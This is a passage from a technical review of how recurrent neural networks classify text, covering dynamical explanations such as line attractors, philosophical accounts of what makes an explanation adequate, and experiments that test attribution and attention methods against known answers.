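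Other versions add the extra weights described earlier, the beginning and end of the review, or both. The table shows the percentage of test reviews each version classified correctly and how much of the GRU's advantage over plain word counting it recovered on Yelp.

| Model | Yelp | Share of the GRU's advantage | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 93.57 | 0% | 89.47 |
| Beginning and end rescale the usual weights | 93.99 | 19% | 89.57 |
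| Modifiers rescale the usual weights | 94.76 | 52% | 89.90 |
| Modifiers use extra weights for each word | 95.40 | 81% | 90.68 |
| Modifiers, beginning and end all use extra weights | 95.63 | 91% | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 100% | 89.63 |

Besides the word weights, the rescaling version needs only a strength and a time constant for each of 400 modifiers, 800 numbers in all, and it recovers about half of the advantage. The three extra weights per word add 270,000 numbers and recover a further 29%. So the useful interactions in Yelp reviews are partly regular, with one rule covering many words, and partly specific to individual words. The specific part takes many more numbers to describe, although many of the extra weights may contribute very little.

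The GRU itself gives extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Opening words count for more because its starting state lies off the line, in the same region as its state after "extremely". Words near the end count for more because a word's initial effect is larger than its lasting effect and takes about 50 words to settle. Neither emphasis matters much for accuracy. Removing the emphasis on the opening reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, and removing the emphasis on the ending reduced it by 20.

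### Does the simple model explain the network?

The fullest word-counting model and the GRU have similar scores on Yelp, but they could disagree on up to 8.5% of the reviews, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report how often they disagree. The word-counting model's score also does not show that it describes one network in particular. On Yelp it scores higher than their LSTM, and on IMDB it scores higher than the GRU but recovers only about 60% of the LSTM's advantage.

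More importantly, they trained the simple model's weights on the review labels rather than copying them from the GRU. Any model that can represent negation would learn from those labels that "not" reverses "bad", because people write that way. The simple model's success is therefore evidence about reviews at least as much as about the network. If we knew only the two scores, we could say only that the simple model matches the network's performance.

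But the model's fading effects, separate treatment of the beginning and end, and three extra weights per word all came from measurements of the GRU's state, and the removal experiment shows that the GRU relies on the modifier directions. These results are good evidence that the model has the same general form as the GRU's main computation. They do not show that the model and the GRU give a particular word after "not" the same weight, so it would be risky to use the model to explain why the GRU misjudged a particular review.

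### Other tasks and other solutions

A line suits a task with two opposite answers. Earlier work on text classification suggested that the state should need one dimension fewer than the number of classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studied networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or reporting the weather, so the expected number was six. With 20 units, GRUs and simple recurrent networks needed four dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, and LSTMs needed five.

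The final states formed seven clear clusters, but a GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points, along with four saddles. The fixed points therefore do not correspond one to one with the types of request. This is possible because the output depends on the state after the last word, and a short request may end before the state settles. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues list fixed points only for GRUs and simple recurrent networks, so it is unclear whether LSTMs have the same arrangement.

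The geometry also helped them diagnose errors. They trained a GRU on questions to an airline, nearly three quarters of which were about flights in general. It was 93.7% accurate overall but did badly on rare types of question. Questions about meals, which had only six training examples, did not form their own cluster. Those about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the output weights for that type pointed in the wrong direction. These faults might need different repairs, which the accuracy figures alone would not reveal. The evidence is thin, though, since the test contained only six questions about meals and eight about flight numbers.

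Researchers disagree about how far one network's dynamics generalize to others trained on the same task. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that trained networks can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. But *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a range of solutions to each task, some of which differed visibly only when the networks had to extrapolate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also describes more than one mechanism for a single task.

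Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, help reconcile these results. They trained 40 simple recurrent networks to add up one of two signals, with a cue indicating which. All 40 learned the same solution, a line attractor for each signal. They then trained more networks, penalizing activity that could be used to predict the earlier networks' activity. The new networks also solved the task, but they stored the total in oscillating activity instead of at fixed points. So ordinary training favors simple solutions even when others exist, which helps people who want to describe trained networks. But they can't infer a line attractor from good performance, and have to check each network for one.

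Finding a stable fixed point is also weak evidence that training created it. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes the same image over several internal steps. Its fixed point moves from step to step, and the state follows one step behind. But an untrained version of the network also had stable fixed points, so the state's attraction to them comes from the network's design.

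Some newer models update their state with an explicit linear rule. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the eigenvalues of this rule are parameters of the design. Researchers can therefore compute how long such a model keeps a number without searching for fixed points, but they still have to find out what the number represents.

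## What should an explanation of such a model provide?

Phrase scores, an extracted automaton and a line attractor can all accurately describe the same LSTM, and none makes the others unnecessary, because they answer different questions. Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends first on what someone wants to know. Philosophers also disagree about what an explanation must contain, and on some accounts an LSTM's weights already explain its predictions.

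### Different questions about the same prediction

Suppose an LSTM labels the review "not bad" as positive. People might ask at least four things about this:

- Why did it give this output? Scores for the words and the phrase may be enough.
- Why did it give this output and not some other one? The answer depends on the alternative.
- How does it classify reviews in general? This calls for something like the line attractor with its modifier directions.
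- Why did training produce a network that works this way? The answer has to mention the training texts, the network's design and the learning rule.

The explanation of an output depends on the alternative it is compared with, which is easy to overlook. In the two-unit network, "not bad" gives +0.61, while "bad" and "not good" both give −0.61. If someone asks why "not bad" is positive when "bad" is negative, the answer is the word "not". If they ask why it is positive when "not good" is negative, the answer is the word "bad".

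In an LSTM with several classes, the alternative also determines which scores matter. Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{z_j - z_k}$$

A word that adds 1 to the scores for both "positive" and "neutral" makes "negative" less likely, but it does not help explain why the LSTM chose "positive" over "neutral".

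### Derivation from laws

The classic philosophical account treats an explanation as a derivation. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) use the example of a mercury thermometer placed in hot water. The mercury drops at first because the glass warms and expands, which leaves more room inside. The mercury then rises because it warms too and expands more than glass does. The explanation logically derives the drop and rise from particular conditions, such as the hot water and the glass tube, and general laws about heat.

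Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an adequate explanation of an event. The description of the event must follow logically from the explanation, and the derivation must require at least one general law. The explanation must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and it must be true. They add that a fully adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event.

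The weights of the small film-review LSTM come very close to meeting these requirements. We can treat the weights and the words of a 20-word review as the particular conditions, and the LSTM's equations as the laws. We can then deduce the predicted probability with about six million multiplications, and anyone can check it by running the network. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, rejects the view that all explanations must be deductions, because physics strongly suggests that the universe is not deterministic. This objection does not apply to a trained LSTM, which in principle always gives the same output for the same text.

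The weak point is whether the equations are laws. The philosopher James Woodward lists several proposed criteria for laws, including that a law does not refer to particular objects. The equations meet this criterion because they hold for every LSTM, but they do so only because they define what an LSTM is, whereas the expansion of mercury is a discovery about the world.

Everyday explanations do much worse by this standard. Hempel and Oppenheim consider the claim that a car overturned because a tire blew out at high speed. They regard this explanation as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. "The label is negative because of the phrase 'not worth the time'" is incomplete in the same way, since other reviews may contain the phrase and still get a positive label. Most users would want this answer, even though it falls short of the standard and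 a calculation that would take a person over ten weeks meets it.

### What would change under intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, replaces laws with a weaker requirement. A successful explanation traces how the event depends on other things, using a generalization that stays true under certain changes. Hitchcock and Woodward give a formula for the height of a plant:

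$$Y = a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2 + U$$

Here $Y$ is the height, $X_1$ the amount of water, $X_2$ the amount of fertilizer and $U$ unknown sources of error. The formula is not a law of nature, but it explains the height if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have been with more water, because it lets us answer a question about what would have happened if things had been different.

By this standard, the rule that "not" reverses the next word explains why the two-unit network gives +0.61 for "not bad". The rule correctly predicts that the output would be −0.61 either without "not" or with "good" in place of "bad". A mere correlation might not support such predictions. If happy customers often mentioned weekends, the word "weekend" would help us guess an LSTM's label, but adding it to a review might not change the label.

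A list of weights passes this test, because anyone with the weights and a computer can change a word or a hidden value, run the network again and see what happens. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that early versions of the account seem to give no reason to prefer high-level explanations to fine-grained ones. The weights provide more answers about the effects of such changes than any summary could, but they don't provide a pattern in those answers, so a user could try a thousand changes and still not know what to expect from the next one.

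### Parts and their organization

Biologists and neuroscientists often explain something by describing the mechanism behind it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. Williams and colleagues, drawing on Craver and other philosophers, apply this kind of explanation to neural networks and stress that it shows people how to change or control the outcome.

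The explanation of the subject–verb agreement circuit is a good example. Researchers know which units store the subject's number, which unit keeps later nouns from changing it, and how these units work together. They also know which unit to disable to cause errors with plural subjects.

A list of weights includes every unit and connection but does not show what any of them contributes to agreement. Individual units could count as parts of a mechanism, since Williams and colleagues accept that a system can have mechanisms at several levels, none more real than the others. But they also say that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a description of the thing to explain. The weights describe a mechanism for multiplying and adding numbers. To explain agreement, researchers have to define it and then find the parts responsible for it.

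### An answer to someone's question

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, which has a topic, a set of alternatives and a standard of relevance. The last two depend on the context. This fits the example of "not bad", where the right answer changed with the alternative. A list of weights is not an explanation in this sense because it stays the same whatever the question is.

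An answer can fit the question and still be false. If someone asks why the LSTM called a review negative and not positive, "because of the word 'boring'" is the right kind of answer even if that word did not affect the LSTM's output. Judging explanations only by how well they fit the question would reward plausible but unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

### Unification and compression

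Some philosophers hold that an explanation should show how many facts follow from few principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to measure this. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1$ to $x_n$, they compare the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid E)}$$

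Suppose we test ten adjectives and find that "not" reverses all of them. One explanation is that "not" treats all adjectives alike. If we had thought it equally likely to reverse them or leave them unchanged, the probability of ten reversals was 1/2. Another explanation is that each adjective has its own entry, with a separate 1/2 chance of reversal, which makes the probability of ten reversals 1/1,024. Each single reversal has a probability of 1/2 under both explanations, so the product of the ten individual probabilities is 1/1,024 in either case. The measure is therefore 9 bits for the single rule and 0 for the separate entries.

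A related view links understanding to compression. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow the philosopher Wilkenfeld's idea that we understand a set of observations if we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. The film-review LSTM's weights are already a compressed description of its behavior, since they take up about ten million bits, far less than a table of its outputs for every possible review. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. The compression also has to help people understand, which ten million bits of weights don't do.

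### Transparency and explanation after the fact

In machine learning, Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations given after the fact, which may be useful without showing how the model works.

A model can be transparent in three ways. First, a person can step through a whole prediction in reasonable time. The small LSTM fails this test because stepping through one prediction would take more than ten weeks. Second, each part of the model has a meaning, as a word's coefficient does. Third, people understand the learning procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always arrives at the same solution. Linear models have this last property, but deep networks do not.

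Explanations after the fact include written reasons, pictures, scores for single inputs and examples of similar cases. For example, users of an LSTM could look up the training reviews whose final hidden states are closest to that of a new review, as doctors cite earlier cases to support a treatment. Lipton observes that people are not transparent in any of the three ways, so we can only explain ourselves after the fact. Such explanations don't require a simpler model, but they can mislead. Colleges, for example, have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

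Lipton also describes a drawback of linear models. In one comparison, they could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks only with heavily hand-engineered inputs. The models were still linear, but their coefficients no longer applied to quantities with an obvious meaning.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. For a sentiment LSTM, this might be that it adds up praise and complaint and adjusts the words after a modifier.
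- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program carries out the algorithm, for example how gates make the adjustment.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, including the hardware and the data. Suppose a program cut a review off after 40 words and lost a final "but I loved it". Neither the algorithm nor the weights would reveal this.

Creel argues that people can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Anyone can trace every step of a small network, yet it may still be unclear why those steps give the correct label. This describes the problem with LSTMs well. It is also a weaker claim than the argument Duede attributes to Creel, that nobody can know the algorithm because the network developed it on its own. Creel writes that such a program "may fail" to be functionally transparent and that the matter is unclear "without further analysis",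 which leaves room for research to find the algorithm. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) cites Creel's division and notes that the useful form of transparency depends on the task, but it develops a different framework and uses "structural" in another sense.

### Who asks what

Zednik sorts the questions by who needs the answers. He builds on the work of David Marr, who studied vision and in 1982 proposed analyzing any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why that is appropriate, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Zednik turns these levels into four questions. The table shows who typically asks each question about his example, a loan-scoring system, and adds an answer for a film-review LSTM.

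| Question | Who typically asks it at a bank | Example for a film-review LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | The teller who enters the data | It turns a review into a probability |
| Why does it do that? | The loan officer, the applicant or a regulator | "Awful" lowers the probability because people write it about films they dislike |
| How does it do it? | The software engineer | Each word moves the state along a line |
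| Where does it do it? | The hardware engineer | On a certain chip in a certain data center |

Zednik's "why" question is about the world as well as the model. In an old and probably invented story, a network learned to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks, but only because the photographs of friendly tanks showed sunny weather. A complete list of its inputs and outputs would describe what it did on those photographs, but a person would also have to know about the weather to understand why it gave those outputs.

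For "how" questions, Zednik thinks single weights are rarely useful, because nobody can tell in advance whether changing one will transform the network's behavior or have no visible effect. A better answer describes the steps of the computation. Zednik's example is a study by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema of recurrent networks that evaluate expressions such as "(5−((2−3)+7))". A network could work out each bracket when it closes (2−3 = −1, then −1+7 = 6, then 5−6 = −1). Or it could keep a running total and flip signs as needed (5−2 = 3, then 3+3 = 6, then 6−7 = −1). Both methods give the same result, but just after reading the "3", a network using the first should hold −1 and one using the second should hold 6.

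Hupkes and colleagues trained separate classifiers to read these values from the hidden states, and the results fit the running total better. This briefly answers a "how" question, but as Zednik notes, it doesn't show how to change the network's behavior.

Marr's levels help organize questions but do not answer them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, the levels apply only trivially to a trained network. The network's vectors would be the representations, and the whole computation from input to output would be the algorithm.

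### Explaining how the network learned

Perhaps people should explain a model's training rather than its weights, since the training code is much shorter. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest this for neural networks and, by analogy, for brains. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, but the trained network's knowledge consists of millions of weights. They argue that, for now, we understand such networks best through their design, objective and learning rule.

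Their main reason is that much of what a network learns may have no short description. Although tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, a player who follows three rules never loses. But nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, and someone who knows a few good rules still has a lot to learn. Many facts about the world are also arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network has to store them to use them.

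Explanations based on training have had some success with recurrent networks. The shrinking error signal explains why simple recurrent networks fail to retain a distant word such as "flights", and van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts when hidden states merge into an automaton. But the training code is the same for every review, so it reveals little about why an LSTM classified a particular review as hostile.

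It is also unclear whether training is easier to explain. Lipton writes that we don't understand how deep learning's training procedures work, despite their power. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that complexity makes the learning process opaque. In complex systems, the parts and the constraints on them keep changing each other, so researchers often cannot find a useful formula for how the whole system develops.

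Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic. They agree that complexity is the main obstacle, but point out that researchers can record every weight and error during training. They see a theory emerging that predicts overall statistics. They do not want the theory to cover everything, because a map that showed every detail of the world would be as big as the world. They expect it to work alongside research on what trained networks compute, as physics does alongside biology. So even if the theory succeeds, it will not replace a description of a particular LSTM.

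### Accuracy and relevance

A year after presenting contextual decomposition, Murdoch and Yu helped to write a general framework for judging interpretations. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, ask for three things:

- Predictive accuracy means that the model fits the data. An average is not enough, since a model may do much worse on one class of cases, and the result should survive small changes to the data and the model.
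- Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which the interpretation "objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model.
- Relevancy means that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem it has chosen.

Descriptive accuracy is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues say descriptive accuracy often conflicts with predictive accuracy, because simple models are easier to describe but may fit complicated data less well. On the Treebank, the linear model's coefficients described it exactly, but it was four points less accurate than the LSTM.

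An LSTM's predictive accuracy matters if people want to use it to learn about reviews. If the LSTM handles negation incorrectly, even a perfect description of it will mislead them about how people write. But an engineer repairing that LSTM wants an explanation of exactly this error, so the LSTM's poor accuracy does not count against the explanation.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still uses this framework, as the first tier of a longer evaluation. It also defines relevance more strictly for people who want to contest a decision. They need an explanation that addresses the values built into the system, because an accurate description alone would not help them challenge those values. Lipton similarly argued that a legally required explanation is useful only if it makes claims that could turn out false and gives people a way to contest them.

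### Valid explanations and explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network valid if it meets four conditions: it is about the network itself and not the larger system around it, it refers to things that really exist inside the network, it traces a step-by-step causal chain, and it makes predictions that could prove wrong.

The agreement circuit meets these conditions well. An automaton that L\* extracts from an LSTM's answers describes the network and makes testable predictions, but its states may not correspond to anything inside the LSTM, and someone would have to look for them there to find out. The word-counting model with modifiers has a similar problem, because its weights came from the review labels and do not refer to anything in the GRU.

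Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness, which is stricter than matching the model's outputs. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's own, layer by layer. For the arithmetic networks, this measure would distinguish the two strategies even though both give −1. A drawback of the definition is that the list of weights counts as perfectly faithful, because it reproduces every intermediate value exactly.

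They therefore choose between valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, which include accuracy, consistency, simplicity, unification, an appeal to general principles and success with new data. They regard these virtues as signs that an explanation is true. Standards beyond validity are needed because two teams studying the same task produced contradictory explanations of the same model, and both seemed valid.

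### Can a simpler explanation be less true?

"Simple" has several meanings, and they can favor different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that can generate it. The film-review LSTM's weights are complex by the first two measures, with 315,168 numbers that take ten million bits to describe. But if everyone already has the training reviews, a short program containing the training code and the random seed could regenerate all the weights, at least on identical hardware. The LSTM is very simple by the third measure, although the program does not explain any of its predictions.

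Simplicity also competes with accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the following score, where $k(E)$ measures its complexity:

$$\log_2 P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

Suppose the explanation gives "not" a 99% chance of reversing any of 2,000 adjectives, but the LSTM does not reverse "terrible". If the data contains one example of "not terrible", adding an exception improves the fit by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. Specifying one adjective out of 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so the score is better without the exception. With two examples, the fit improves by 13.3 bits and the score is better with the exception, even though the LSTM handles "terrible" the same way in both cases.

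This preference for simplicity makes sense when data is scarce, because a strange observation may be a fluke. Researchers who have the LSTM can check by running "not terrible" in a hundred more texts. The evidence so far is mixed on whether simpler explanations of networks are more likely to be true. Qian and Pehlevan found that ordinary training favored simple solutions, but for the LSTM trained on digits, the 118-state automaton was closer to the truth than the simple one.

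### Does understanding need a human-sized description?

Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far, nobody has had a meaningful understanding of a system without a compact description of it. They would consider a description useful if it let people write a working network directly, without training. Meeting this high standard doesn't guarantee an explanation of a trained network. ARC hand-built a network that finds the second-largest number, but most of the network trained for the same task remained unexplained.

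Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize well. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider research on the inner workings of networks hopeless if it is false. Lillicrap and Kording allow that understanding a network trained on a complex task may be impossible, or possible only for minds greater than ours. No one has proved either view, and each could be right about different networks. For example, a network that tracks parity has a two-state description, while one that stores thousands of facts about balloons and clowns may have no short description.

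A long description can still be usable if people only need a small part of it at a time. Lipton points out that a decision tree may be huge even though the path to any one prediction is short. Similarly, the word-counting model with modifiers uses only a few dozen weights for one short review. Those weights are enough for someone asking about that review, but not for someone who wants to know how the model treats reviews in general.

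*Transparency as Answerability* separates whether an answer is available from whether the person receiving it can understand it. This distinction is useful for LSTMs because their weights make an enormous number of answers available, and the complaint that LSTMs are black boxes is mostly about understanding those answers.

### Does "interpretability" mean one thing?

Lipton's answer is no, and later usage supports it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that explainability and interpretability have no universally accepted definitions. They use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates the same two aims but treats both as goals of interpretability research.

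The definitions even differ about what people should learn. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as extracting knowledge about relationships in the data, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi want knowledge about the network. A restaurant owner can learn something about unhappy customers from the phrase "never go back there", even if a researcher learns little from it about the LSTM that helped to find it. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which sense they mean and to show that the model has that property.

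### Criteria for an adequate explanation

Most of these accounts agree on four criteria for explaining an LSTM's predictions:

- The explanation is true of the LSTM, at least approximately and for the cases it claims to cover.
- It makes clear what it explains and, for a single prediction, which alternative it has in mind.
- It has consequences that someone could check and find false.
- It applies to more cases than the one that prompted the question, so that people can predict what would happen with a different text.

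They conflict on the following:

- **Length.** Lillicrap and Kording require a compact description for understanding. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions set no limit on length.
- **Audience.** Van Fraassen, Zednik and Murdoch and colleagues judge an explanation partly by who asked for it. Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions do not mention the person asking.
- **Internal parts.** Mechanistic accounts and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require them. Woodward's account can accept an explanation that only relates inputs to outputs.
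- **Training.** Lillicrap and Kording would explain a network by how it learned, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for the computation it performs now.
- **Number of correct explanations.** Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues expect several, each suited to a different purpose.
- **The model's own accuracy.** Murdoch and colleagues count it as part of a good interpretation, but someone who wants to explain the LSTM's mistakes does not need it.

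## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

An adequate explanation must be true of the LSTM, which we can't check from the explanation alone. Researchers have compared explanations with known answers, searched for rival explanations of the same prediction, and changed values inside a network to see whether it reacts as the explanation predicts. Each test can expose a false explanation, but passing one is often weaker evidence than it seems.

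### Why plausibility is no test

Suppose an LSTM calls long reviews negative because most long reviews in its training data were complaints. One method highlights "terrible" and "waste" in these reviews, while another gives every word the same small score. People would probably highlight those words too, so a test based on human highlights would favor the first method, even though the second is closer to what the LSTM does. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to measure faithfulness with human annotations for this reason.

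The opposite mistake is to reject a faithful explanation because it looks odd. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues point out that strange word scores can come from a bad explanation method or from a classifier's mistake. Their sentiment LSTM rated "never a must-see film" as very positive. An explanation that gave "never" hardly any weight would look wrong but might be accurate.

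### Arithmetic tasks with known answers

Researchers can check an explanation without relying on intuition if they know which inputs the network must be using. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, or to subtract the second from the first. Each step of the sequence has two slots. The two numbers that matter appear in one slot, and distracting numbers fill the other. For subtraction, a good explanation method should give scores that rise with the first number and fall with the second, and it should give the distracting numbers no score.

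For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell and 17 weights. The table shows the average correlation, in percent, between each method's scores and the two numbers that mattered. The last column shows the share of the total score, ignoring signs, assigned to those numbers.

| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Subtraction, share on the two numbers |
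|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, all credit to the signal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, equal split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

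Addition is the easier test because a model can do it while ignoring the order of the numbers. Subtraction requires the LSTM to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Contextual decomposition (CD) handled addition perfectly, but in subtraction it gave the first number a score with the wrong sign on average. Arras and colleagues suspect this happened because the gates were almost fully open or closed, where CD's way of splitting a squashing function is inaccurate.

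Leave-one-out probably failed because every training sequence contained exactly two relevant numbers, so deleting one produced a kind of sequence the LSTMs had never been trained on. The scores correctly describe what the network does with that unfamiliar sequence, but they are wrong as a measure of how much each number contributed to the original result.

Arras and colleagues treat the test as a minimum requirement, since a method that passes it may still fail on a more complex network. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, they report that their favored method, LRP with all credit to the signal, did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suggest that the LSTM may then use its gates to store the numbers, and this version of LRP gives gates no credit.

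CD did much better on a different test. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences from film reviews, deleted up to three words from each in order of their scores, and measured how the LSTM's accuracy changed. On their scale, deleting random words scored 0% and deleting words in the order given by a version of leave-one-out scored 100%. For correctly classified sentences, LRP reached 97%, CD 92% and gradient times input only 66%. On subtraction, gradient times input had done better than CD. The deletion test favors leave-one-out by design, because both consist of deleting words and watching the output. It mainly measures whether a method finds words whose deletion matters, and doesn't show how the LSTM combined them.

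### LSTMs with weights set by hand

A trained LSTM may solve even a simple task in an unexpected way. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand. One task was to detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two LSTMs for this task. One used seven counters, including one for the number of "b"s that have an "a" before them. The other simulated a finite automaton, and its forget gates were always closed so that it rewrote its state at every letter. Neither made any errors.

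In "acb", only the "a" and the "b" matter. LRP missed the "a" in the counting LSTM because that letter does not itself raise the counter that determines the output. In the automaton LSTM, gradients, gradient times input and LRP gave a score only to the last letter. In "aacb", deleting either "a" changes nothing because the other one is still there, so leave-one-out gave both of them zero in the counting LSTM, although deleting both would change the answer.

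Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letters one at a time, recomputing the scores after each deletion, until the string no longer contained any of the pairs. The best possible choice of letters removes 42.7% of the string on average, and random choices remove 96.1%. Deletion guided by integrated gradients removed 47.5% for the counting LSTM, which is close to perfect, and 94.9% for the automaton LSTM, which is close to random. The two networks compute the same function, so this difference in explanation quality came entirely from how they compute it. Leave-one-out was less sensitive to the design, removing 61.8% for the counting LSTM and 52.6% for the automaton LSTM.

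Hao's gates are almost exactly 0 or 1. Training usually produces less extreme values, so attribution methods may do better on trained LSTMs. But nobody knows in advance which of the two designs a trained LSTM resembles, so it is hard to choose a method for it. Hao did not test CD but suggests it as a candidate for the same networks.

### The debate about attention weights

Many LSTM classifiers of the late 2010s included attention. Instead of passing on only the last hidden state, such a network computes a weighted average of the hidden states at all the words:

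$$\bar{h} = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + \dots + a_T h_T$$

The weights $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1, and the network computes new ones for each text. People often read them as an explanation, so if "awful" has a weight of 0.8, it seems to be the main reason for a negative label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading of attention weights on LSTM classifiers. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores for the same words. They also kept the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same prediction, which they often found. If attention can shift from "awful" to "the" while barely changing the output, then the weight on "awful" did not make the prediction negative.

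This can happen because each of an LSTM's hidden states summarizes other words as well as its own, especially if the network reads the text in both directions. Suppose the hidden states at "awful" and "the" would each give a score of −2 by themselves. Any weighted average of them also gives −2, so the weights don't affect this prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text. A network learns its attention weights together with its hidden states, so a trained network might never produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than those from the new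 networks, so they carry information about which words are useful. On some datasets, however, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights can explain little about the predictions there.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction is often compatible with many sets of attention weights, which is a serious objection to presenting one set as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this doesn't make the learned weights meaningless, and argued that whether they explain a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation. But their simpler model only shows that the weights point to informative words, not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which a faithful explanation would have to establish.

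### Information that a network stores but does not use

Tests of a network's internal states face a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a network and information that the network uses. In the two-unit network that reads "not bad", we can read the adjective's value exactly from the difference between the two stores. But the output is the sum of the stores, so changing the difference by any amount while keeping the sum the same would not affect the output.

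Interventions can distinguish these cases, but researchers can know that a component matters without knowing what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the bird recovers from the problems caused by permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role. In neural networks, an intervention can also understate a component's role, because later parts of a transformer sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs and deriving predictions that other accounts would not make.

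### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction is a precise way to test a whole algorithm as an explanation of a network. Suppose a network receives four symbols, split into a left pair and a right pair. It must output "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, then outputs "yes" if L and R are equal.

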